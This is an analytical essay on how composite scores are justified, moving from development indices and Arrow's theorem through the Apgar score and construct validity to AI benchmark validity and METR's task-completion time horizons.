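Fleurbaey (2018) makes a stronger case in *On Human Development Indicators*, a later paper for UNDP. He argues that an extra year of life is worth more to a person who can spend it in good conditions, since anyone would rather have the year with Italy's income and schooling than with Zimbabwe's. It doesn't follow that saving lives in Zimbabwe matters less, because how well off a country is and how much priority it deserves are separate questions. A world that gives priority to the worst off may still put Zimbabwe first. Fleurbaey thinks UNDP confuses readers by publishing an answer only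 to the first question.

This answers the objection that the index values a year of life less in Zimbabwe than in Italy, but it is a weaker answer to Ravallion's comparison of a year with a dollar inside Zimbabwe. Fleurbaey's reasoning allows a year to be worth almost nothing if income is so low that life is barely worth living, but then the index's zero point for income, 163 dollars, has to be that low. Ravallion thinks it is arguably too high. Fleurbaey accepts that the geometric mean is very sensitive to the choice of zeros near the bottom of the scale, and that UNDP needs either strong arguments for its zeros or checks that its conclusions hold under other choices.

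Better trade-offs don't guarantee a better index. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the Chakravarty indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. Both trade-offs and rankings can be checked against what people believe on reflection, and an index that passes one check can fail the other.

### Weights from prices and weights from index makers

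*Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2011) divides composite indices into two types. In the first, existing theory and practice constrain which components the index includes and how it combines them. Gross domestic product, for example, combines tonnes of steel with numbers of haircuts by multiplying each quantity by its price and adding the results. In competitive markets without distortions, prices are defensible weights because they reflect the rates at which people exchange goods. Economists know when prices are poor weights, for instance under rationing, and have methods for correcting them.

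In the second type, which Ravallion calls mashup indices, the makers choose the components and weights freely, limited mainly by the available data. The HDI is one, and so is the Multidimensional Poverty Index, which gives a third of the weight each to health, education and living standards. Child mortality is one of two health indicators, so it gets a sixth, while each of the six indicators of living standards gets an eighteenth. The death of a child therefore counts as much as three deprivations in living standards together: a dirt floor, cooking with wood, and having no radio, television, telephone, bicycle or car. Probably no one would have chosen this trade-off if asked directly.

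Averaging ranks makes the trade-offs between indicators even harder to see. The World Bank's Doing Business Index averaged a country's ranks on ten indicators, such as how easy it was to open a business or enforce a contract. The effect of cutting a delay by one day depended on how many other countries ranked just ahead, so nobody could tell from the formula how much improvement on one indicator would offset a decline on another.

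An AI model's cost per task is a composite of the first type, since it adds up processor time, electricity and other inputs at their prices. Test accuracy has no market price, so a composite of accuracy and cost usually belongs to the second type. It is closer to the first type when a company knows how much a wrong answer costs it.

Prices are not neutral either, because they depend on who has money to spend. Ravallion notes that a measure of social welfare would have to discount national income for inequality. Prices still have the advantage that the maker of the index did not choose them to suit the result.

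### Whose values count

BenchCouncil wants evaluators to agree on a value function. But the users of a public ranking may have different preferences, and no voting rule is sure to combine those preferences coherently.

Suppose three groups of users rank models A, B and C. From best to worst, the first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A value function can represent each group's ranking, but it can't represent the majority's preferences because they form a cycle.

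The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. In its usual modern form, Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn the rankings of two or more people, over three or more options, into one complete and transitive group ranking. No such rule meets all four of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
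- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

The third condition rules out the problem with the rescaled scores, where including a useless model changed the order of A and B. The theorem applies to measures as well as people. If an evaluator treats accuracy, cost and speed as three voters and uses only the models' rank order on each, no method of combining those rankings can meet all four conditions.

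Arrow's result is less discouraging when people disagree in a limited way. Suppose all users value a model at its accuracy minus k times its cost and differ only in the rate k. As k rises, a user can switch from the more expensive of two models to the cheaper one, but never back. With an odd number of users, the majority therefore agrees with the user who has the median k on every pair of models, so majority preferences cannot form a cycle. If three users have rates of 0.5, 1 and 4, the median rate of 1 ranks A above B, as two of the three users do. The mean rate, about 1.83, would rank B first. This gives a community that wants a single rate some reason to choose the median over the mean. The argument fails with three or more measures, because users can then differ in more than one rate.

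Evaluators can also publish results for many weightings instead of choosing one. For A and B, a single sentence gives readers more information than either ranking: A is better for anyone who would give up less than 1.25 percentage points to save a dollar, and B is better for everyone else.

When an index combines many measures, the effect of changing their weights can be hard to summarise. Ravallion cites a study of 20 social indicators in which Luxembourg ranked anywhere from 3rd to 113th depending on the weighting method, although one or two of the methods were implausible. Index producers often report that scores under different weights correlate closely with the originals. One alternative ranking for the Doing Business Index had a correlation of 0.98 with the published one, but one country still fell from about 50th to 80th. A high correlation is therefore much less reassuring to someone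 making a decision about that country than to someone interested in the ranking as a whole.

### Asking stakeholders for the weights

*A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (Waggoner, 2026) proposes basing the weights of AI benchmarks on the preferences of people the models affect. Researchers would show these stakeholders hypothetical results that differ in measures such as accuracy, speed and ease of interpretation, and ask which they prefer. Conjoint analysis, a statistical method, then estimates how much each level of each measure adds to a person's utility. Waggoner adds up these amounts for each measure, converts the total into a weight, and combines the weights of different groups. The weights would change as preferences and models change.

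Asking people to choose between complete results is a good way to find exchange rates because it forces them to give something up. But Waggoner then weights each measure by the total of its utilities, which can lose those rates. Suppose a survey shows accuracies of 80% and 90%, and a stakeholder's utilities for them are 0 and 1, for a total of 1. If the researchers add a level of 85% with a utility of 0.5, the total rises to 1.5 and accuracy gets more weight, although the stakeholder's preferences haven't changed. Under another common convention, the utilities for each measure always sum to zero, so the totals can't distinguish between measures. The researchers should instead divide the difference in utility between two levels by the difference in percentage points, which gives the utility of each point.

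Converting utilities into weights causes a similar problem. Waggoner requires mainly that a higher utility should never produce a lower weight, and suggests several functions. If two measures have utilities of 2 and 1, a linear function makes the first weight twice the second, an exponential function makes it 2.7 times as large, and a logistic function only 1.2 times. All three functions put the weights in the same order, but the ratio between the weights determines which model scores highest, and that ratio depends on the researchers' choice of function as well as on the stakeholders' answers.

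Waggoner avoids Arrow's theorem by adding up strengths of preference instead of using rankings alone. This requires a common scale for different people's utilities, and somebody must decide how much each group counts. Waggoner's formula gives each group a weight, which might reflect its size or institutional priority, but the survey cannot determine that weight. For example, even a fair survey of patients, doctors and hospital managers would not settle whether a thousand patients should outweigh ten doctors.

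The rule for updating the weights has two parts. One follows the stakeholders' latest answers, and the other responds to the models' results, for example by discouraging large differences among the measures so that no single one dominates. Someone has to set the balance between the two parts, and a model's score could change from one year to the next even if the model and everyone's preferences stayed the same.

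Waggoner's paper is purely theoretical, so nobody yet knows whether stakeholders' answers would be consistent enough to yield usable weights, or whether the resulting benchmark would rank models differently from a plain average. As a small first test, researchers could survey one group of users to get their weights, then check how often those weights predict the same users' choices between pairs of models that were not in the survey.

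## Scores validated by theory or prediction

In 1953 the doctor Virginia Apgar proposed a quick way to rate the condition of a newborn baby. Someone in the delivery room rates each of five signs (heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour) as 0, 1 or 2 and adds the ratings to get a score from 0 to 10. According to *The Apgar score has survived the test of time* (2005), Apgar wanted to compare obstetric practices, pain relief for mothers and the results of resuscitation, and chose signs that staff could easily learn to assess. Hospitals all over the world use the score, although it is not a physical quantity and is not based on a stated value function.

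In *The continuing value of the Apgar score*, Casey, McIntire and Leveno (2001) tested how well the score predicts death in the first 28 days of life. They studied the records of 151,891 babies born at one public hospital between 1988 and 1998, leaving out twins, babies with malformations and those born before 26 weeks. Among 13,399 babies born early, 315 in 1,000 died if their score five minutes after birth was 0 to 3, compared with 5 in 1,000 if it was 7 to 10. Among 132,228 born at term, the rates were 244 and 0.2 in 1,000.

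Some researchers had proposed the acidity (pH) of blood from the umbilical artery as a more objective measure. Acidity is an accepted quantity in chemistry, yet it predicted death less strongly than the score did. In babies born at term, the risk of death was 1,460 times as high with a score of 0 to 3, and 180 times as high with a pH of 7.0 or less. The comparison favours the score somewhat, because cord blood shows the baby's state at birth, while a score at five minutes also reflects the baby's response to treatment. Even so, a doctor who dropped the score because it has no physical meaning would lose useful information.

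### Prediction or hidden preference

A defender of BenchCouncil's rule could say that the Apgar sum is an unwritten value function. It gives all five signs equal weight, so a baby who is blue all over and a baby who is not breathing both score 8 if their other four signs are perfect. These equal scores mean that somebody regards the two conditions as equally bad if the sum is a value function, but that the two babies have about the same chance of survival if it is a prediction.

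The score is better understood as a predictor, because doctors would check it by following babies to see whether they survive, not by asking people what they prefer. If breathing turned out to matter more for survival than colour, doctors would have a reason to give it more weight, whatever anybody wanted. People's concerns explain why doctors want to predict death, but they don't determine the weights.

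The score also breaks Stevens's rules about scale types, because it adds ratings that each record only an order. Coding the ratings as 0, 1 and 3 instead of 0, 1 and 2 would keep that order but could change which of two babies has the higher total. Doctors can trust the usual coding because babies with low totals on it have died at higher rates.

That record covers only the outcome researchers checked. Hankins, Raju and colleagues, in *The Apgar score*, object that people have wrongly used the score to predict specific neurological problems in babies born at term. *Association of Apgar scores with death and neurologic disability* (2009) notes that the score was not designed to predict anything beyond the period just after birth.

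### Construct validity

Doctors can test the Apgar score against infant deaths because everyone agrees on which babies died. A psychologist who writes an anxiety test has no such outcome to compare it with.

A committee of the American Psychological Association studied how to validate psychological tests from 1950 to 1954. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, report that it distinguished four types of validity. To check predictive or concurrent validity, a researcher correlates test scores with a separate measure of the outcome of interest. A test has content validity if its questions cover the subject. The committee's main innovation was the term "construct validity", for tests of properties that have no agreed outcome to check against.

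Cronbach and Meehl proposed validating such a test through a theory, which they pictured as a network of laws linking the construct to test scores and other observations. A theory of anxiety might predict that scores rise before an exam, fall after a sedative and agree with what observers notice. Each success supports both the test and the theory. A failure is harder to interpret because, as the statistician David Hand (1996) points out in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, the test may be poor, the theory may be wrong, or researchers may have measured the other variables badly.

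Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, merged the separate types of validity into one. For Messick, validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the test itself, and every kind of evidence bears on whether that interpretation is justified. Tests commonly leave out part of the construct or produce scores that also depend on something irrelevant to it.

For example, a history test with long, difficult questions is partly a test of reading, so a weak reader's score will understate their knowledge of history. But if an employer uses the test to predict performance in a job that requires both history and reading, the same questions may improve the prediction.

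Messick also counted the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity, which remains controversial. If a history test keeps weak readers out of a course they could have passed, the harm comes from a flaw in the measurement. But if the people excluded really know too little history, the measurement is sound, and whether to exclude them is a matter of policy.

This approach requires much more than an explicit formula, but it has no fixed standard for how much evidence is enough. Messick required a compelling overall argument but no particular kind of evidence, so a test's author can choose the studies the test is most likely to pass. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers test their measures as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

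### A property that causes the scores

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines validity more simply and strictly. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer is a valid measure of temperature because heat makes mercury expand. An AI model's release date is not a valid measure of reasoning, however closely the two correlate, because making a model better at reasoning would not change the date.

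The attribute doesn't have to be physical, so this definition resembles the middle reading of BenchCouncil's rule, under which a metric must represent some property of the world that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. But Borsboom and colleagues also require that property to cause differences in the score. The computer buyer's score, mislabelled "reliability", meets BenchCouncil's three criteria but fails this requirement, because breaking down less often does not make a computer use less time or energy.

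The difficulty is showing that the attribute exists, because different causes can produce the same scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, describes a case with four tests. As a numerical example, suppose tests 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.64, as do tests 3 and 4, and every other pair has a correlation of 0.32.

- Two related abilities could explain this. If each test has a correlation of 0.8 with its ability, and the abilities have a correlation of 0.5, then tests of the same ability correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and tests of different abilities at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32.
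- One general ability and two unrelated special skills could explain it too. If general ability accounts for 32% of the variation in each test and a special skill for another 32%, tests that share a skill correlate at 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 and the others at 0.32.

Both explanations fit the correlations perfectly, so adding more test-takers would not distinguish them. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore defines validity causally and uses Messick's approach to gather evidence for it. This combination is sensible, and AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists in applying it because they can change a model's training and see which scores change. If training on one skill raises scores only on tests 1 and 2, that is evidence about causes that correlations alone cannot provide.

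### Causes and components

The causal definition suits scores whose items share a cause. Ten thermometers in a room agree because the room's temperature affects them all. Psychologists model the answers to many questionnaires in the same way, as effects of a latent variable, an unobserved property inferred from the pattern of answers. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that such models make sense only if the latent variable is real. They add that a model of the differences between people does not show that the same variable operates within any one person.

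Other composites are defined by their items. The three components of the Human Development Index, for example, are health, education and income, and they are not assumed to be effects of a hidden quantity of development. If a country improved its schools without any change in health or income, its index would correctly rise. Composites of this kind need different evidence from those whose items are assumed to reflect a hidden quantity.

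| | A latent variable causes the items | The items make up the index |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between items | Expected, since they share a cause | Not required |
| Effect of dropping an item | A less precise measure of the same property | An index of something else |
| Evidence needed | That changing the property changes the items, and that no other cause explains the pattern | Reasons for including these items with these weights |

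Confusing the two can damage a good index. Removing every item that correlates poorly with the others would improve a set of thermometers, but it might remove from the Human Development Index the component on which countries' scores differ most from their scores on the other components.

BenchCouncil's rule works well for an index made up of its items, because somebody has to choose the weights and a value function makes that choice explicit. The rule is less useful when a latent variable causes the items, because the right weight for an item then depends on how closely it follows that variable, which is a matter of fact. BenchCouncil could accept such a score as a quantity with independent significance, but someone would first have to show that the variable exists and affects the answers, and the rule contains no method for doing so.

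The Apgar score is hard to classify as validated by either theory or prediction. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, cite it as a composite of five distinct signs that need not correlate. But a lack of oxygen could plausibly affect all five, and Casey, quoted by Science Blog (2001), found it unsurprising that signs of vital activity should reflect a baby's chances of survival. The score does not simply measure acidity. In *Correlation of the one minute Apgar score and umbilical cord acid base*, a study of 212 births, 60% of babies who scored below 7 had a normal pH. About half of this group had been intubated and suctioned, which can itself lower the score. Doctors can use a low score as a warning without knowing its cause, but they would need to know the cause to choose a treatment from the score alone.

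### Pragmatic measurement

In the interview *Measuring sticks*, Hand (2017) draws a broader distinction between representational and pragmatic measurement. Representational measurement assigns numbers so that relationships between the numbers match relationships between the objects, as in Campbell's weighing of stones. Pragmatic measurement defines a concept and measures it at the same time. Hand gives inflation as an example, and Oxford University Press (2016) notes that no definition of inflation is "right", because the choice depends on how people want to use the figure.

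If rents rise by 2% and food prices by 10%, a household that spends equally on both faces inflation of 6%, while one that spends four-fifths of its money on rent faces 3.6%. The prices alone don't determine a single true rate for everybody, so a government that wants to protect pensioners from rising prices should weight prices by pensioners' spending.

Hand's 1996 paper called measurement of this kind "operational" and associated it with prediction. A score can predict well without representing any mechanism. Hand treated latent variables as constructs that researchers define through the observed answers, which contradicts Borsboom and colleagues.

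Each view fits some scores better than others. A quality-of-life scale plausibly has no meaning beyond its components, so adding a question about sleep changes what "quality of life" means on that scale. But researchers who ask which of two reasoning tests is more accurate assume that reasoning exists apart from both tests, because if each test defined its own concept, neither could be wrong. Hand quotes another critic, Niederée, who thought that defining a phenomenon by its measuring procedure suited bureaucrats but usually begged the question in science. Hand replied that shared conventions are useful to other people too, and that measures are justified if they predict well.

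Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and Jablonka (2025), in *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine learning systems in materials science*, apply this contrast between pragmatic and representational measurement to AI. They treat it as a continuum and place benchmarks along it by their own judgement. They put ChemBench, their chemistry test for language models, near the pragmatic end. They built its first version from university exams and other available sources, and found it hard to say which skills it measures. Researchers can still use it to compare models, although the ranking changes with the scoring rule, for instance when harder questions count for more. For a later benchmark, MaCBench, they designed tasks to test specific hypotheses about what models can do, which they describe as a move towards representational measurement.

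The later design is better because a failure on a narrow task is easier to explain. But Alampara and colleagues conflate careful task design, which makes it clearer what a model did, with representational measurement, which also requires a property whose structure the numbers match. If a model reads 60% of one type of chart correctly and 30% of another, the scores show how well it read each type, but not that a single ability lies behind both results.

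They also hold that pragmatic scores can be validated only by their usefulness and have meaning only in comparison with other scores. The first claim seems right for inflation. The second is too strong, since an Apgar score of 2 is alarming even if it is the only score a hospital records that day, because of what happened to earlier babies with similar scores.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Developers of AI benchmarks usually present them as measures of a property such as reasoning, so they need evidence for that interpretation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how often they supply it. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, dated 2018 to 2024, to 2,189. A language model screened out clearly unsuitable papers, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers narrowed these to 445 that introduced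 or substantially changed a benchmark for language models.

The reviewers recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the property to be measured | 78.2% |
| Treated that property as a composite of several abilities | 61.2% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test to compare models | 16.0% |
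| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Contested definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", made up 47.8% of the total. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers with only a suggestion that their design captured users' intentions better.

These figures are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. It measured only what authors reported, so some benchmarks with no reported evidence of validity may still be valid.

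Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to show that a score's validity depends heavily on how it is interpreted. They consider the GSM8K score generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, although models have probably seen some of them in training. It is much weaker evidence of logical reasoning in general, because the problems also require reading and arithmetic. Both interpretations use the same formula, the share of answers that exactly match the key, and BenchCouncil's rule would give the same result for both.

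### Testing the labels

Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks behave as their labels imply. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities (such as knowledge and reasoning) and 39 for aspects of safety (such as bias and refusing harmful requests). They grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure and compared the resulting model rankings. If the labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and a reasoning benchmark should agree less with a benchmark of something else (discriminant validity). They dropped eight benchmarks because models barely differed on them or formatting distorted the results.

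Capability benchmarks for the same skill gave similar results, but so did most of those for different skills. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another, and only summarisation was distinct. Many safety benchmarks with the same label correlated weakly or not at all. The benchmarks may be faulty, or the label may cover several different things.

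In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing an answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. AI judges graded the free-response refusal benchmarks, so format and concept partly overlap, and exactly how much each contributes is uncertain. But rankings should not depend much on format if the scores reflect only the property each benchmark is meant to measure.

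The clearest case is BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, with an absolute correlation 0.15 higher on average. This accuracy is a precisely defined ratio of counts, so a rule about quantities and formulas gives no reason to doubt it. Evaluators discovered the problem by comparing scores and reading the questions.

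However, two scores can correlate without measuring the same property. Among children of different ages, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Language models' scores may likewise correlate because larger models are better at nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the "capabilities" extracted by standard latent variable models are often proxies for model size. Lauderdale (2022), in *Pragmatic Social Measurement*, warns more generally of researchers who are unsure what they want to measure and fit such a model in the hope that their concept is whatever best explains the variation.

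Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. Their results therefore show that rankings of these models give little reason to separate knowledge from reasoning, but don't prove that the two are the same property. In Kearns's alternative, model size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. This approach predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fitting better than one based on scaling laws alone. Comparing models of the same size, or training a model to improve one skill, would be a more direct test.

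### When predictions stop working

BenchCouncil's defenders can reasonably reply that a prediction may fail outside the population that supplied the evidence, while an explicit formula gives the same result everywhere.

The Apgar score shows how large the difference can be. *Preterm Neonatal Mortality and Its Associated Factors in Ethiopia* pools several studies of preterm babies. A score below 7 at one minute was not significantly associated with death, but a score below 7 at five minutes was associated with about 1.8 times the risk. In Casey and colleagues' American hospital, preterm babies who scored 0 to 3 at five minutes died 63 times as often as those who scored 7 or more. The figures are not directly comparable, because the Ethiopian analysis grouped all scores below 7 and adjusted for other risks. Even so, a doctor would be unwise to apply the American death rates to an Ethiopian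 ward.

The Apgar score also predicts newborn deaths outside the United States. *Apgar score and neonatal mortality in China*, which draws on national data, found that babies with a low score at five minutes had about 127 times the risk of death. Across all hospitals, babies who scored 3 or less at both one and five minutes had 220 times the risk of babies with normal scores, and in one class of hospital they had 400 times the risk. Because the size of the effect varies, the probability of death that goes with a low score has to be estimated locally.

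Checking a score against outcomes can also mislead if the outcome data are faulty. *Use and implications of the Apgar score in evaluating resuscitation of newborns* covers four hospitals in a lower-middle-income country, one of which sent its critically ill babies elsewhere and so recorded no deaths. Anyone who checked the score against that hospital's records would conclude that a low score did not predict death.

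Predictions also fail when people start to optimise the score. Managers at the American bank Wells Fargo judged staff partly by how many further accounts their customers opened. Hand recounts that staff responded by opening accounts without the customers' knowledge. The number of accounts may once have been a fair sign of good service, but it stopped being one when people's jobs depended on it. A benchmark score can likewise stop being a fair sign of a model's ability if developers train the model on similar questions.

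This example also weakens the argument of BenchCouncil's defenders. The number of accounts was a simple count with an exact definition, and it became misleading even though it was still correct. With an explicit formula, outsiders can verify the calculation, but staff also know exactly what to inflate.

The formula's advantage is that people can check it immediately. Anyone with the same computer and programs can repeat a running-time measurement and recalculate a purchase score. A rating of a baby's colour is harder to verify once the colour has changed, and a forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known. That delay matters most for AI models, which developers may replace before anyone has enough outcomes to judge the forecast. A company that uses a benchmark to predict how many customer requests a model will resolve should therefore keep the scoring formula fixed and re-estimate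 the forecast whenever the models or customers change.

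## AI capability scores in hours or money

A benchmark score of 60% means little to someone who does not know how hard the tasks are, so some evaluators express an AI model's capability in hours of human work or in dollars. Time is a base quantity, so hours seem to fit BenchCouncil's rule especially well, though a score in hours need not be the duration of anything the model does.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

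METR, a research non-profit, publishes the best-known score in hours. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks on which the model should succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. The model is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it can do.

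The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to do the task as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

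If p is the probability of success and t is the task length in minutes, the curve is

logit p = a − b log₂ t

The logit of p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is zero when p is 50%. A higher a means more success at every task length, and the logit falls by b each time the task length t doubles. Setting the logit to zero gives log₂ t = a/b, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power of a/b.

Suppose model C has a = 6 and b = 1, while model D has a = 3.6 and b = 0.6. In both cases a/b is 6, so both models have a horizon of 2⁶ = 64 minutes, but they succeed at different rates on tasks of almost every other length.

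| Task length | Model C succeeds | Model D succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% | 78% |
| 64 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 13% | 24% |

At 80% success the logit is about 1.39, so model C's 80% horizon is about 24 minutes and model D's is about 13. C suits someone with many short jobs, and D suits someone with long jobs who can tolerate failures. METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons. Which matters more depends on how bad a failure is for the user, so ranking models by either one involves a preference, even though the unit is the hour.

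The 50% is an average across tasks, but it is also easy to misread as the model's chance of success on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, a user who gives it two attempts at every task will get about 58% of them done, instead of the 75% expected if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

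### How a better model can get a shorter horizon

In March, METR (2026) examined how much the results depend on the choice of curve. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When the analyst changed the model's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

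This happened because the logistic curve gives failure on a very short task a probability near zero. A few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which can move the point where it crosses 50% to a longer task length. Removing them makes the curve steeper and can move that point back to a shorter length. A combined score should not fall when some of its components improve and none gets worse, so this is a fault in the fitted number, and the familiar unit makes it harder to notice.

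Fitting other reasonable curves changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about two. The logistic curve that best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks used one slope for all models. With a shared slope, models with equal 50% horizons also have equal 80% horizons, so they cannot differ the way C and D do. METR's data therefore give little reason to think real models' slopes differ as much as C's and D's.

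The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few research-engineering problems on which the model did very well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the same model's horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

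### Equal ratios of minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's results for 26 AIs and 228 tasks. They replaced log₂ t with a curve fitted to the results, which could be steep in some places and flat in others but could never fall. The curve is close to a straight line except from 2 to 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat, so on average a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes two.

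In an example with invented numbers, the logit of success is an AI's ability minus the task's difficulty, and the difficulty is 2.0 for a 3-minute task, 2.4 for a 30-minute task and 5.4 for a 5-hour task. An AI with an ability of 2.0 has a horizon of 3 minutes. Raising its ability to 2.4 lengthens the horizon to 30 minutes, but its success on 3-minute tasks rises only from 50% to 60%. Another tenfold increase, to 5 hours, requires an ability of 5.4, which raises its success on 30-minute tasks from 50% to 95%. Both increases look equally large on METR's chart, which plots horizons on a logarithmic scale.

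*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, so none can show whether capability is growing exponentially or slowing down. The flat region is good evidence for this view in METR's case. "The horizon doubled" is still meaningful, because it describes minutes of human time and remains true when the minutes are converted to hours. But it doesn't follow that capability doubled, or that it rose by as much as it did the previous time the horizon doubled.

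Nguyen and Fithian want to keep the time horizon because human time predicts AI difficulty well across METR's software tasks overall and gives people a scale they can interpret. They recommend publishing it with two diagnostic plots. One plots each task's human time against its estimated difficulty for AI, to reveal flat regions. The other shows each AI's chance of success at fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Where the lines for two lengths are close together, an AI needs little improvement to move its horizon from one length to the other.

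This is a good compromise, since a reader of the second plot can see how much more often a new AI succeeds without trusting the conversion into minutes. The correction matters less for recent models than for old ones. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted unseen results better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures, but much of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AIs, the old and new curves nearly coincide. More importantly, they warn that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep regions, and nothing in the present data rules this out.

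They also found that METR's horizons may be less accurate estimates of human time than the unit suggests. When they rescaled the AIs' estimated abilities, which have no unit, the results matched METR's horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own improved horizons did. Part of this match arises because they chose the rescaling's two constants to produce the best fit. Still, a method that assumes a straight line may rank abilities well but convert some of them to the wrong number of minutes.

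### Whose hours?

METR has no usable human timing for many tasks, for instance because nobody attempted them or nobody succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, it uses an expert's estimate instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Timings are scarcest for the long tasks that now test the best models. In January, METR (2026) had human timings for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. METR's March analysis suggests that 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task estimated at eight hours could easily take two hours or 32.

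*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis from late November, carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through to the final results. An error as large as the typical difference between people raised or lowered horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

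The doubling time is more robust because it depends on the ratios between horizons. If every recorded time is half what it should be, every horizon is also half what it should be, and those ratios stay the same. An error that varies with task length would not cancel. For example, if METR gave its longest tasks to its fastest engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short for a typical engineer. The best models' horizons would then be too short as well, and the real doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

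Two scores in hours may measure human time differently. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to another set of machine-learning tasks, but uses a language model's estimates of how long a median AI researcher would take without AI. METR timed experienced professionals and let them use language models on some research tasks. Help from AI shortens the human time, so the same model gets a shorter horizon. METR's professionals also came to each task without background knowledge. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, who may need much longer than someone who knows the project.

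Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, consider hours better than bare percentages but object that the reference group is narrow. They would instead grade each question by the share of the world's population that could answer it. On a scale with base 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and one that one person in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. This makes the reference group explicit and the same for every subject. However, nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population on these questions, so they use a language model to extrapolate from school tests and other limited samples, whereas METR's hours are usually based on people who did the task.

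### The figures for November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's latest update, reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed new tasks because it considered measurements above 16 hours on the old ones unreliable.

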